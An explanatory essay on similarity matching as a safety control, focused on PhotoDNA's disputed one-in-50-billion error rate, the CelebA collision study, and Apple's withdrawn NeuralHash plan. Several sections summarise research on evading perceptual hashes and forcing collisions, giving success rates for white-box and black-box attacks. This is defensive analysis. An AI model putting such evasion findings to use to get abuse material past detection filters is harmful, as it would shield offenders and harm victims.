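# Similarity matching as a safety control, and how it fares against adversaries who optimize

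## How similarity matching works and what an adversary can change

Similarity matching screens new material by comparing each item with a stored set of known bad items and flagging whatever comes close enough to one of them. The stored set, called the reference list, may hold the items themselves or only short fingerprints of them. Online platforms screen uploads this way for known images of child sexual abuse. Companies that make DNA to order compare customers' sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and software engineers use the same idea to find copied or malicious code. Some AI developers also check what a model produces before the user receives it, and some of these output filters use similarity matching.

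Similarity matching accepts close matches because harmful material seldom returns in exactly the same form. People resize photographs or rename the variables in a program, and the result does the same harm. A control that failed under such changes would catch very little, so its builders design it to ignore them. An adversary then has a fairly well-defined task, which is to find a change that the control does not ignore and that leaves the harm in place.

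### From exact matches to close ones

Exact matching, the simplest case, compares cryptographic hashes, which turn a file of any length into a short string of bits. Under NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US federal standard for one family of hash functions, any change to the input will very probably change the output. Two different files therefore almost never share a hash, so false alarms are very rare. But changing a single bit of the file defeats the match, as McKeown and Buchanan (2023) point out in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*.

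A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that changes little when the image looks only slightly different. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes perceptual hashes, which show whether two images are very similar, from cryptographic hashes, which identify exact matches.

A similarity matcher consists of a function f that computes a fingerprint f(x) from an item x, a distance d between fingerprints, and a threshold t, the largest distance that still counts as a match. It flags x if d(f(x), f(r)) ≤ t for some item r on the reference list. When fingerprints are strings of bits, d is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ, so 1011 and 1001 are at distance 1. Some systems instead score similarity and flag items that score above a threshold, which is equivalent. The same definition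 works for items other than images. For a DNA order, f(x) can be the sequence itself, and for a program it can be the code with its formatting and names removed.

### What the matcher measures and what people care about

The rule d ≤ t determines whether two items are close under f, but the people who run the control want to know whether the new item is as harmful as the one on the list. The method works because the two answers usually agree. When they differ, the control either fails to match harmful material that it should (a miss, or false negative) or treats harmless material as if it were on the list (a false match, or false positive).

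Both errors can happen by accident. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, call a false match between two different items a natural collision if nobody altered either item to cause it. An adversary causes the errors deliberately. Evasion means altering bad material so that it no longer matches but keeps what makes it harmful. The original and the altered copy are then equally harmful but not close. A forced collision is harmless material altered to match an item on the list, so the two are close but not equally harmful. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel mention that an adversary could use one to incriminate somebody by sending them an innocent-looking picture that matches illegal content. An adversary can also alter the listed item instead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes an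 attacker who alters an item before it enters the reference list, so that it will later collide with somebody else's harmless file.

Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) define evasion and collision formally in *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates*. Let P(x, y) equal 1 if two images are truly similar and 0 if not. Evasion is then a pair with P = 1 that the hash comparison rejects, and a collision is a pair with P = 0 that it accepts. To prove guarantees, they need a P that a computer can evaluate, and they choose one based on the difference between pixel values. Their guarantees therefore concern pixel distance, not harm. For example, a mirrored photograph differs from the original at almost every pixel, but any viewer can see that it is the same photograph.

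Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that finding a distance that tracks human judgement perfectly is no easier than solving the whole classification problem. With such a distance, every item would lie nearer to items of its own kind than to items of any other kind, so anyone could classify a new item without error by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. In screening, a distance d that tracked harm exactly would be a complete detector of harm and would need only a handful of labelled examples, but nobody has such a detector, so real matchers rely on longer reference lists.

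When a distance measure captures similarity of meaning imperfectly, reducing one kind of error increases another. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, a paper from 2018, had already distinguished changes that fool the model from changes of meaning that the model ignores. Tramèr and colleagues tested the tradeoff on images of handwritten digits. They used a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, its answer was correct and would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they made images that people read as a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images from an automated search and on only 12% of those made by hand. The guarantee itself caused errors, because it kept the classifier's answer the same even when the digit had changed. The study tested only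 digit classifiers, not matchers, but any control that guarantees a match within some distance carries the same risk.

### Accidental edits and chosen ones

Young and colleagues write that perceptual hashes excel at matching through non-adversarial edits such as format conversion and mild loss of quality. Surviving a thousand such edits doesn't show that a matcher will survive most edits, partly because of what a probabilistic guarantee covers. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (2021) describes the usual guarantee, which is that for any inputs fixed before the algorithm makes its random choices, the algorithm will behave correctly with high probability. An adversary instead sees the function first and then chooses the inputs. Asghar and colleagues therefore define the two cases separately, and reserve the word "robust" for hashes that still work when the adversary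 has a full description of the function. An error that affects one input in a million hardly matters to ordinary users, but it may be all an adversary needs if they can search for that input and use it repeatedly.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that an adversary can flip a classifier's decision with a much smaller change to an image than random noise requires. An image with n numerical values is a point in n-dimensional space, and the decision changes at a boundary near that point. The smallest change that flips the decision moves the image straight towards the boundary. Only about 1/√n of a random change's length points in that direction, so random noise has to be about √n times larger to cross the boundary. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388. Even an adversary who searches only a randomly chosen 1% of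 the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum.

The result holds where the boundary is not too sharply curved. Fawzi and colleagues proved it for classifiers, which include a matcher that compares uploads with one fixed reference image, since it sorts them into matches and non-matches. Unlike random noise, everyday edits such as resizing and compression follow patterns. Builders tune their hashes to withstand those patterns, so success against these edits is weaker evidence of how a hash will handle other changes.

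An adversary's success also depends on their access to the matching system. An adversary with white-box access can inspect the matching algorithm itself, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. NIST (2025) defines these terms for machine learning in general and recognises a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. It describes white-box attacks as a test against the worst case and black-box attacks as the most practical.

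Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested eight perceptual hashes that use neural networks against both ordinary edits and deliberate attacks. Compression, cropping, rotation and similar edits caused misses in under 1% of cases for every hash. White-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average. Black-box attacks averaged 20.6%, ranging from no successes against two of the hashes to 73.1% against another. Both averages cover three sizes of permitted change, the largest of which visibly degrades the image.

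In the configuration that Sun and colleagues tested, one of the two hashes that withstood every black-box attack also matched every pair of unrelated images they gave it. A matcher that accepts nearly every pair will rarely miss a real match, but it flags too many unrelated images to be usable.

### What a looser threshold costs

Raising t makes evasion harder, because an altered copy must differ in more bits to avoid a match, but it also increases false matches. Suppose fingerprints have 16 bits, and for two unrelated items each bit agrees or differs like the toss of a fair coin, which is the behaviour McKeown and Buchanan expect of a good perceptual hash. There are then 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely patterns of agreement. With t = 3, the patterns that count as a match are the one with no differences, the 16 with one, the 120 with two and the 560 with three. The chance of a false match is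 therefore 697 out of 65,536, or about 1%. Raising t to 5 adds 1,820 patterns with four differences and 4,368 with five, which increases that chance to about 10.5%.

Suppose an everyday edit flips each bit of a fingerprint independently with a probability of 5%. An adversary instead chooses the edit, and needs to flip only one bit more than t allows.

| Threshold t | Two unrelated items match | An unrelated item matches something on a list of ten | An everyday edit causes a miss | Bits an adversary must flip |
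|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1% | 10% | 0.7% | 4 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 32% | 0.09% | 5 |
| 5 | 10.5% | 67% | 0.01% | 6 |

Raising t from 3 to 5 makes false matches ten times as common and requires the adversary to flip two more bits. It adds little protection against accidental changes, which were hardly a problem at t = 3. Unrelated items differ in eight bits on average, so at t = 8 the control would flag more than half of all items, even with a single item on the list.

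Longer fingerprints make it easier to tell altered copies from unrelated images if the extra bits carry independent information, but often they don't. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million pairs of unrelated photographs and recorded the share of bits that differed in each pair. For PDQ, Facebook's 256-bit hash, that share had a standard deviation of 0.032, almost exactly what 256 coin tosses would give. For Wavehash, a 64-bit hash, the standard deviation was 0.124, close to the 0.125 that 16 tosses would give and nearly twice the 0.063 that 64 would give. Wavehash also gave 5,527 of the million photographs the same fingerprint.

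Deployed systems face the same trade-off. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel loosened the threshold on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash for known abuse images, misses fell from 24.1% to 17.8% while false matches rose from 1 to 32 in a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Young and colleagues recommend that people review potential matches by hand. Review can stop a false match from harming anyone, but a looser threshold gives reviewers more matches to check.

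### Three questions to ask of every case

What an adversary must preserve depends on the material. For an abuse image it is what a viewer sees, for a program what the code does when it runs, and for a redesigned protein its biological function. This requirement determines how many changes the adversary can try. Someone who only needs a picture to stay recognisable has many more options than someone who needs it to look untouched, so an experiment that allows only invisible changes will understate the first person's options.

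How easily an adversary can check that a changed item still works depends on the item. Looking at a picture takes almost no effort and running a program takes little, but testing a protein can require a laboratory. Experiments with images of digits by Tramèr and colleagues give some idea of how much easy, reliable checking helps. The aim there was to change an image's meaning rather than preserve it, but the search still depended on human judgement. At the larger size of permitted change, people relabelled images from an automated search 37% of the time, compared with 88% for images made by people who could see the effect of their changes.

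How easily an adversary can test the matcher depends partly on where it runs and how it responds. An adversary can inspect a program on their own phone more closely than one on a company's server, and they learn more from a service that answers every submission immediately than from one that answers late or not at all. Their ability to test a matcher can also change after it goes into use. Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's algorithm, but leaked code now lets outsiders compute its fingerprints for any image.

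## PhotoDNA and the matching of known abuse images

PhotoDNA is the most widely used tool for finding copies of known child sexual abuse images. Microsoft developed it with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, and released it in 2009. According to Microsoft's *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits* page, the company donated it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such images, and offers it free to law enforcement. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel list Facebook, Gmail, Reddit and Discord among the services that run it, and quote an official European count of more than 150 organisations. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Farid (2019) credited PhotoDNA with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received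 in 2018.

The 2008 standard for such a tool was at most one false match in 50 billion and correct detection of at least 99% of abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA on photographs of faces and concluded in 2026 that it met neither requirement. Whether they are right about false matches depends on what the 50 billion refers to, which Farid has described in two different ways.

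### Looking only for copies

In the early 2000s, technology companies said they could not build software to detect abuse images. The software would have had to judge whether a picture showed a child, whether the child was under age and whether the content was sexually explicit. Farid thought the companies were right. He told Fairbrother (2021) on the *Safeguarding Podcast* about a meeting in Washington where Ernie Allen, then head of NCMEC, said that its examiners had already checked millions of abuse images by hand and that the same images kept circulating for years. Farid suggested that the companies stop trying to recognise abuse and look only for copies of images that a person had already identified.

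People decide which images belong on the reference list, and PhotoDNA only checks whether other images match them. Every image on the original list showed a child under 12 and an explicit sexual act, and human moderators had checked each one three times. Farid said the list held 12 signatures during testing and had since grown to 80,000. PhotoDNA cannot find a newly made abuse image until somebody adds it to the list.

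Microsoft has published only an outline of how PhotoDNA works. Microsoft (2009) described a signature, or hash, that captures an image's essential characteristics, and Farid calls it "just a bunch of numbers". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel add that PhotoDNA uses conventional image processing, with no neural network. Methods of this kind usually convert every image to a standard size, often in greyscale, and then calculate numbers from features such as changes in brightness across the picture. A PhotoDNA hash is 1,152 bits long.

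Farid told Fairbrother that PhotoDNA is a compromise between recognising altered copies and telling different images apart. He said it withstands some modifications, "but not all modifications".

### The requirements of 2008

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote four requirements from a 2018 article by Farid. The technology had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, and it could misclassify an image as child pornography "at a rate of no more than one in 50 billion". It had to classify such images correctly at least 99% of the time, and it was not allowed to extract or share any identifiable image content.

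By their account, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid jointly set these requirements for perceptual hashes. In 2021, however, Farid recalled them as requirements for the companies' original task of recognising abuse, which he had persuaded the companies to drop. When Fairbrother read him the same terms, he agreed that they were "set up to fail" and said that any one of them would still be impossible to meet. So it isn't clear that anyone checked PhotoDNA against the four requirements before its release.

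The second requirement nevertheless became PhotoDNA's advertised error rate. Farid's 2019 testimony gives "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" without explaining how it was calculated. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) still lists a false positive rate "as low as 1 in 50 billion for some tools". The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC) has instead given a likelihood of 1 in 10 billion.

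### The test on celebrity faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran leaked PhotoDNA code on CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They chose it because abuse images often contain faces, and because they could check matches in a public collection by eye without invading anybody's privacy. At least 4,629 of the photographs duplicate or closely resemble another in the collection, so a good hash should match them. They counted a natural collision when the hash matched two photographs that looked different, and treated the few doubtful cases as correct matches.

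Microsoft has not disclosed which distance or threshold its systems use. The study used Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers, with thresholds of 150 and 175. Martin Steinebach's *An Analysis of PhotoDNA* (2023) had recommended that range on the grounds that it avoided false matches and still caught more than 99% of true ones.

For comparison, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash, the 96-bit hash that Apple proposed in 2021. The table gives the results for unaltered faces.

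| | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | NeuralHash, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural collisions | 1 | 32 | 12 |
| Images involved | 2 | 64 | 24 |
| Known duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% | 64.7% |

Steinebach had found no false matches at distances below 200, but the first one in CelebA came at 144. On an equally large set of photographs without people, neither hash produced any false matches, so the false match rate depends heavily on the type of image.

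NeuralHash shows why faces are difficult. If its 96 bits behaved like independent coin tosses, the first collision would be expected after about 2⁴⁸ images, or 281 trillion. The first collision between different faces came after about 70,000. For photographs without people, every bit equalled 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, roughly as coin tosses would. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that this bias alone would reduce the number of images before the first collision to about 12 trillion. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from bits that vary together. For faces, about 14% of pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for photographs without people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report the same pattern for PhotoDNA.

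NeuralHash's 64.7% miss rate comes from a test that counted only identical hashes as matches. Apple's published documents indicate that its system would also have accepted near matches, which would reduce the misses and add to the 12 collisions. A newer version of NeuralHash, which Apple put on Macs around the end of 2023, also produced 12 collisions on the unaltered faces.

PhotoDNA's miss rates of 24.1% and 17.8% are far above the 1% that the 2008 requirements allow, but they may overstate how often it misses a true copy. The study's examples of duplicates include identical images, differently processed versions of the same photograph, and photographs of one person in a very similar pose. Microsoft describes PhotoDNA as a way to find copies of the same image. Two photographs taken a second apart are different images by that standard, and an examiner would have to list both. If such pairs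 made up just under a quarter of the 4,629 and PhotoDNA missed them all, it could still have caught 99% of the true copies at threshold 150. The published rate combines all three kinds, so it doesn't show how often PhotoDNA missed true copies.

How much the misses matter also depends on the purpose. Farid told Fairbrother that people who trade in abuse images upload hundreds or thousands of them, and that a single match can lead to a warrant and a search of the rest. Suppose PhotoDNA misses each listed image with a probability of 24.1%, independently of the others. Someone who uploads five listed images then has less than a one in a thousand chance (0.241⁵) of escaping every match. The misses are no longer independent if the uploader deliberately alters all the images, since a change that defeats the match once may well do so every time. For a victim who wants every copy of one photograph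 removed, the same miss rate leaves about a quarter of the copies online.

### The effective length of the hash

To estimate what would happen with more images, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated an effective length for each hash. This is the number of fair, independent bits an ideal hash would need to produce the same number of collisions under exact matching.

With an ideal hash of n′ bits, two unrelated images collide with probability 2^(−n′). In a set of N images, any one image avoids colliding with all the others with probability (1 − 2^(−n′))^(N−1). If q is the number of images that collide with at least one other, its expected share of the set is therefore

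q/N = 1 − (1 − 2^(−n′))^(N−1),

and solving for n′ gives

n′ = −log₂(1 − (1 − q/N)^(1/(N−1))).

Removing the 4,629 duplicates leaves N = 197,970 photographs. At threshold 150, q = 2, so q/N is about 0.00001. The probability of a collision in any one comparison is about 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 19.6 billion, and n′ is 34.2 bits. Counting pairs gives the same probability more quickly, since the photographs form 19.6 billion pairs and one pair collided.

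For a set of 100 million images, the first formula gives the expected share that collide with at least one other as 100 million × 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 0.5%. At threshold 175, the effective length falls to 29.2 bits, and the study estimates the share at 16.1%. NeuralHash falls between the two, with 30.7 bits and 5.46%. PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hash can therefore produce more false matches than NeuralHash's 96-bit hash, depending on the threshold.

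These estimates assume that the additional images resemble one another as much as celebrity portraits do. The estimate for threshold 150 is also based on a single collision in 19.6 billion comparisons. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 770 billion to one in 3.5 billion. The share of 100 million images that collide could then be anywhere from 0.01% to 2.8%. The estimate for threshold 175 is much firmer because it is based on 32 collisions.

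### One in 50 billion of what?

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compare the promised one in 50 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹, with their false positive rates of between 10⁻³ and more than 10⁻¹ for the two hashes. By that comparison, PhotoDNA fails by many orders of magnitude. But each of their rates is a share of a set in which every image is compared with every other, and it rises with the size of the set. With the same hash and a threshold of 150, the rate is 0.001% for the photographs in the test and 0.5% for 100 million. Such a rate can't be checked against the promised one in 50 billion until someone specifies what that figure measures.

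A platform compares uploads with a reference list and has no reason to compare them with one another. Comparing 100 million uploads with one another takes 5 quadrillion comparisons, while comparing them with a list of 80,000 entries takes 8 trillion. At one false match per 19.6 billion comparisons, the first procedure would falsely match about 510,000 images, and the second would produce about 400 false matches. The study's estimate of 0.5% therefore greatly overstates the false match rate that a platform with a list of that size should expect at threshold 150.

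If p is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the list has M entries, the chance that a harmless upload matches something on the list is about M × p. The rate per comparison depends on the hash and its threshold, while the rate per image also rises with the length of the list. The next table gives both rates for the face results, using lists of 80,000 and one million entries. A list of a million is plausible, since Farid said in 2021 that NCMEC held tens of millions of identified images and videos.

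| What the rate counts | Faces, threshold 150 | Faces, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 610 million |
| Images checked against 80,000 entries | 1 in 245,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Images checked against 1 million entries | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 610 |

Counted per comparison, the false match rate at threshold 150 is close to the claimed one in 50 billion and compatible with it. At the claimed rate, a test with 19.6 billion comparisons would produce at least one false match about a third of the time. At threshold 175, the claimed rate predicts 0.4 false matches, but the study found 32, so the claim is wrong by a factor of about 80 for faces. Counted per image, PhotoDNA exceeds the claimed rate at both thresholds, by a factor of about 200,000 in the mildest case in the table.

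The documents are inconsistent about whether the designers meant an error rate per image or per comparison. The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying "an image", which most naturally means a rate per image. Farid's testimony implies the same. He compared the figure with a Facebook system that told broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy, and said that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude to compete. That comparison works only if both error rates are per image. But two years later he gave Fairbrother a rate per comparison, saying that PhotoDNA's signatures are distinct "on the order of one to approximately 50 billion" and that the aim was to avoid misidentifying two images.

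The second reading is the more likely origin of PhotoDNA's figure, because a designer can estimate how often two unrelated images will match without knowing how long the list will become. A rate per image would need revising with each new entry. On the second reading, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel have refuted the claim for threshold 175 and left it open for threshold 150. On the wording of the 2008 requirement, their conclusion holds at both thresholds, at least for faces. To keep false matches to one in 50 billion images with a list of a million, the hash would need an effective length of about 55 bits, and the study measured 34 for faces. Legislators who heard the figure beside an AI system's errors per image had little reason to suspect that it might not be a rate per image too.

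A larger test could settle the rate per comparison. If the true rate were one in 50 billion, 150 billion comparisons would produce no false matches only about 5% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a lower rate. About 550,000 different photographs would provide enough pairs. The set of photographs without people produced no false matches in about 20 billion comparisons, which is too few to confirm the claim even for that easier material.

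### What deployed systems report

Celebrity portraits are an imperfect substitute for abuse images. CelebA's images are mostly frontal views, and more than 70% show white people. Portraits with such similar composition probably collide more often than photographs of people in varied rooms and positions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to abuse material to help with an independent test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper. They accept that real material may give somewhat lower error rates, but doubt that the rates would be several orders of magnitude lower.

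Both vendors saw the results before publication. Apple acknowledged the problems and said it had reproduced all the results and was investigating solutions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and state that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version currently deployed.

Farid told The Dartmouth (2011), the college's student newspaper, that Microsoft had scanned a billion images without finding a false positive. If the list of known images held 10,000 entries at the time, a rate of one in 50 billion per comparison would have produced about 200 false positives. So either the list was shorter or PhotoDNA does better on ordinary traffic than its advertised rate, possibly because Microsoft uses a stricter threshold. Even so, a billion images without an error are too few to establish a rate of one in 50 billion images.

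Microsoft's *CY2024 EU CSAM Interim Regulatory Report* gives a much larger total of 9.6 billion images and videos scanned worldwide in 2024, using PhotoDNA and an exact-matching hash called MD5. According to the European Commission, Microsoft identified just over 26,000 of them as abuse material. If the advertised rate of one false match in 50 billion applies to each comparison, checking that many items against a list of 80,000 would produce about 15,000 false matches, and a list of a million would produce about 190,000. Reviewers might then have to reject more matches than they confirm. Microsoft told the Commission that it lacked the data to calculate an error rate, though it had reversed its initial decisions on 34 items.

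Meta publishes an error rate. Its *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) reports that in 2024 the company acted on about 1.5 million images and videos that its matching technology had detected in private messages involving EU users. Users appealed Meta's action on about 76,900 of them, and Meta restored about 1,800, or 0.12% of the 1.5 million. The 2023 rate was 0.32%.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treat the 0.12% as in line with their estimates for PhotoDNA, but it is a share of the items Meta acted on, while their estimates are shares of all the images in a set. Meta's figure depends partly on how much abuse material people send. It also leaves out anyone who was wrongly flagged and never appealed, and some of the 1,800 may have matched an entry that should not have been on the list.

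If all 1,800 restored items were failures of the hash, an error rate of one in 50 billion images would require Meta to have scanned 90 trillion images and videos, or about 200,000 for every person in the EU. Meta's report doesn't say whether the technology was PhotoDNA or how many items were scanned in total. But a rate of one in 50 billion is not credible for a system with that many errors, unless nearly all of them came from the list rather than the hash.

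Google instead calculates its rate from human review. According to the Commission, reviewers did not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that Google's hash matching flagged in the EU in 2024, or 0.54%. This method catches errors whether or not the user complains, so it is the better measure of how often a match is wrong. It doesn't measure how many listed images the system missed, and neither Meta nor Google reports a miss rate to the Commission.

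Whether error rates of this size are acceptable depends on what happens after a match. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, replying to academics who opposed EU scanning rules, compared PhotoDNA with radar guns and airport scanners. It argued that all of them make mistakes, which society handles through procedures that protect innocent people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel agree that human review and appeals can make the errors manageable, but note that review takes time, during which a user may lose access to an account and everything stored in it. This objection is much weaker when a person checks the image before the service takes any action against the user.

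### Adversaries with and without the algorithm

The CelebA test did not include anyone trying to fool the hash. Microsoft had long expected such attempts, and Farid told The Dartmouth in 2011 that the company kept the underlying technology "as confidential as possible" so that criminals could not work out how to evade it. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that attackers who know the algorithm can evade the hash or force collisions within seconds or minutes on a personal laptop, with success rates at or near 100%.

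An earlier study was more reassuring. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Facebook's PDQ against adversaries who could see only the output hashes. They argued that previous work had exaggerated the danger by allowing unlimited attempts and badly damaged images. Their own tests, on 100 photographs, limited each attack to a few thousand attempts per image and counted it as a success only if the image stayed close to the original and the hash changed by a large, fixed amount. They concluded that all three hashes showed "notable robustness".

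The results support this for forced collisions, since every attempt failed against all three hashes. PDQ also resisted evasion, which succeeded at most 1% of the time. But the study's six attacks on PhotoDNA evaded it 0%, 0%, 1%, 19%, 69% and 92% of the time. An adversary can choose the best of the six, so by the study's own figures, black-box evasion of PhotoDNA usually worked, even with limits on attempts and visible damage. The most successful attack on NeuralHash evaded it 28% of the time.

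Madden and colleagues attribute the failures partly to small, irregular variations in the hashes, which make it hard for an adversary to tell whether a change is helping. They propose adding more by flipping a tenth of the bits at random. This cut the two highest success rates against PhotoDNA from 92% and 69% to 27% and 21%. Random flips would also move genuine copies further from their listed originals, so a platform would have to accept more misses or loosen its threshold.

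An attacker who needs only a recognisable picture and can run the leaked PhotoDNA code at home doesn't face the limits that Madden and colleagues set on visible damage and the number of queries. The number of queries alone can matter a great deal. An earlier attack on PDQ, which Madden and colleagues cite for comparison, used up to eight million queries and succeeded 73% of the time under the same limit on visible damage.

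## Apple's NeuralHash proposal of 2021

PhotoDNA runs on companies' servers. In August 2021 Apple proposed to check photographs on its customers' devices instead, using NeuralHash, which came with the operating system. About two weeks later, outsiders extracted the hash function and published a collision. Apple postponed the plan in September and eventually dropped it.

Most of the argument over that collision concerned false accusations, which Apple had prepared for fairly thoroughly. It had no comparable protection against evasion.

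### How the system would have worked

The plan covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. In *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), Apple promised to find collections of known abuse images there without learning anything about customers' other pictures.

A customer's device would first compute a NeuralHash for each photograph. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) extracted the software from a Mac and described the steps in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. The software scales the picture to a standard size, and a neural network turns it into 128 numbers, which define a point z in a 128-dimensional space. Apple had divided that space with 96 planes, each given by a vector bᵢ. Bit i of the hash is 1 if z lies on one side of plane i (bᵢ · z > 0) and 0 otherwise. Apple had trained the network to place altered copies of a picture close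 together and different pictures far apart, so copies should fall on the same side of nearly every plane.

Apple gave the example of a colour photograph whose black-and-white version had the same hash. Caudill (2021) contrasted this with PhotoDNA, which gives altered copies similar hashes rather than identical ones. Identical hashes are easier to compare under encryption, which Apple needed because it wanted to hide the hash list from customers and avoid seeing most of their photographs.

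Each device would hold the list of known hashes in a form it couldn't read. Private set intersection would let the device compare a photograph with the list without learning the result. The device would upload the photograph with a "safety voucher", an encrypted package containing the result and a low-resolution copy. Apple could open only the matching vouchers, and only once an account had passed a set number of matches.

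Threshold secret sharing enforces that limit. It splits a key into shares so that a set number of them can reconstruct the key, but any fewer reveal nothing about it. Similarly, two points determine a straight line, while a line through only one known point could have any slope.

Once an account passed the limit, Apple's servers would use a second, unpublished perceptual hash to check the low-resolution copies against the known images. Human reviewers would look at whatever still matched. If they confirmed abuse material, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

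### Why 30 matches

Critics feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. Apple responded on 13 August with a more detailed document (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021), which gave the initial limit as 30 matches and explained the choice (Apple, 2021).

Apple had compared 100 million harmless photographs with hashes of NCMEC's collection and found 3 false matches. It assumed a worse rate of one in a million and set the match threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Apple described this safety margin as two orders of magnitude, though one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate.

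Suppose each of N photographs falsely matches with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of false matches is λ = Np, and the chance of at least 30 is approximately

λ³⁰e^(−λ)/30!

With p at one in a million, the chance stays below one in a trillion until the library reaches about 5.8 million photographs. That fits Apple's remark that it had assumed every library was larger than the largest real one. Without the limit, a single false match would expose an account. At the rate Apple measured, that would happen to about one in 3,300 people with 10,000 photographs.

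The limit can also compensate for a hash that produces more false matches than Apple assumed. If customers' portraits matched abuse images as often as different celebrity faces matched one another in the 2026 test, a list of 80,000 entries would falsely match one portrait in 20,000, about 50 times Apple's assumed rate. The one-in-a-trillion promise would still hold for a library of 100,000 portraits. With a list of a million entries, the promise would fail once a library reached about 9,400 portraits.

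The calculation assumes that false matches are independent. It doesn't apply if someone deliberately sends a victim 30 forced collisions, and the second hash is meant to handle that case.

### The first collision and the withdrawal

On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that he had found NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system that was already in use. Cory Cornelius soon used Ygvar's work to produce two different images with the same hash. Eric Rescorla, who writes about internet security, discussed both events in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*

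Ygvar also reported that different devices could produce hashes a few bits apart for the same image, because small rounding errors add up over the network's 200-plus layers. Rescorla understood the system to need exact matches. If so, Apple would have to make the hashes consistent across devices or put every variant on the list. Otherwise some devices would miss listed images even when nobody had altered them.

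According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, Apple replied through the news site Motherboard that the extracted hash was a generic version, not the final one. Apple added that it had always intended to let researchers inspect the algorithm, and that the second hash and human reviewers would check any matches.

Apple had postponed the launch by 4 September, according to an update to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, links to his own report of 7 December 2022 that Apple had abandoned the plan. The collision was probably not the main reason, since the objections about surveillance came before it and a better hash would not have answered them.

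### Why customers would have had white-box access

Every customer would have had a copy of the matching software, which Apple presented as an advantage. It planned to ship the same hash, list and match limit worldwide, so that researchers could confirm that the software compared photographs only with that list and that no government had arranged a special version for particular people. Rescorla observed that keeping NeuralHash secret would make evasion harder but would undercut these assurances. Microsoft's secrecy about PhotoDNA kept outsiders from properly testing its error rates until the code leaked.

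An adversary who has the neural network can calculate how small changes to a picture will alter its hash, without submitting guesses to a server. Struppek and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ordinary photographs, with a stand-in list made from 20,580 pictures of dogs. They made about 90% of the photographs match an entry on the list. They could aim for any entry, so this figure doesn't show how often they could match a particular one. They also changed the hash of every photograph, usually with alterations that a viewer would hardly notice.

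Apple could not have stopped the evasion by accepting near matches. Struppek and colleagues succeeded every time even when they required more than half of the hash's 96 bits to change, and the pictures lost only a little visual quality. Unrelated images differ in about as many bits, so a threshold loose enough to catch the altered copies would also match a large share of all photographs.

Several everyday edits also changed the hash, including some that Apple had said would not. People can make such edits without access to the algorithm, so hiding the network would not have solved the whole problem. Struppek and colleagues suggested training the network on manipulated images to make it more robust, but doubted that this would ever make it fully secure.

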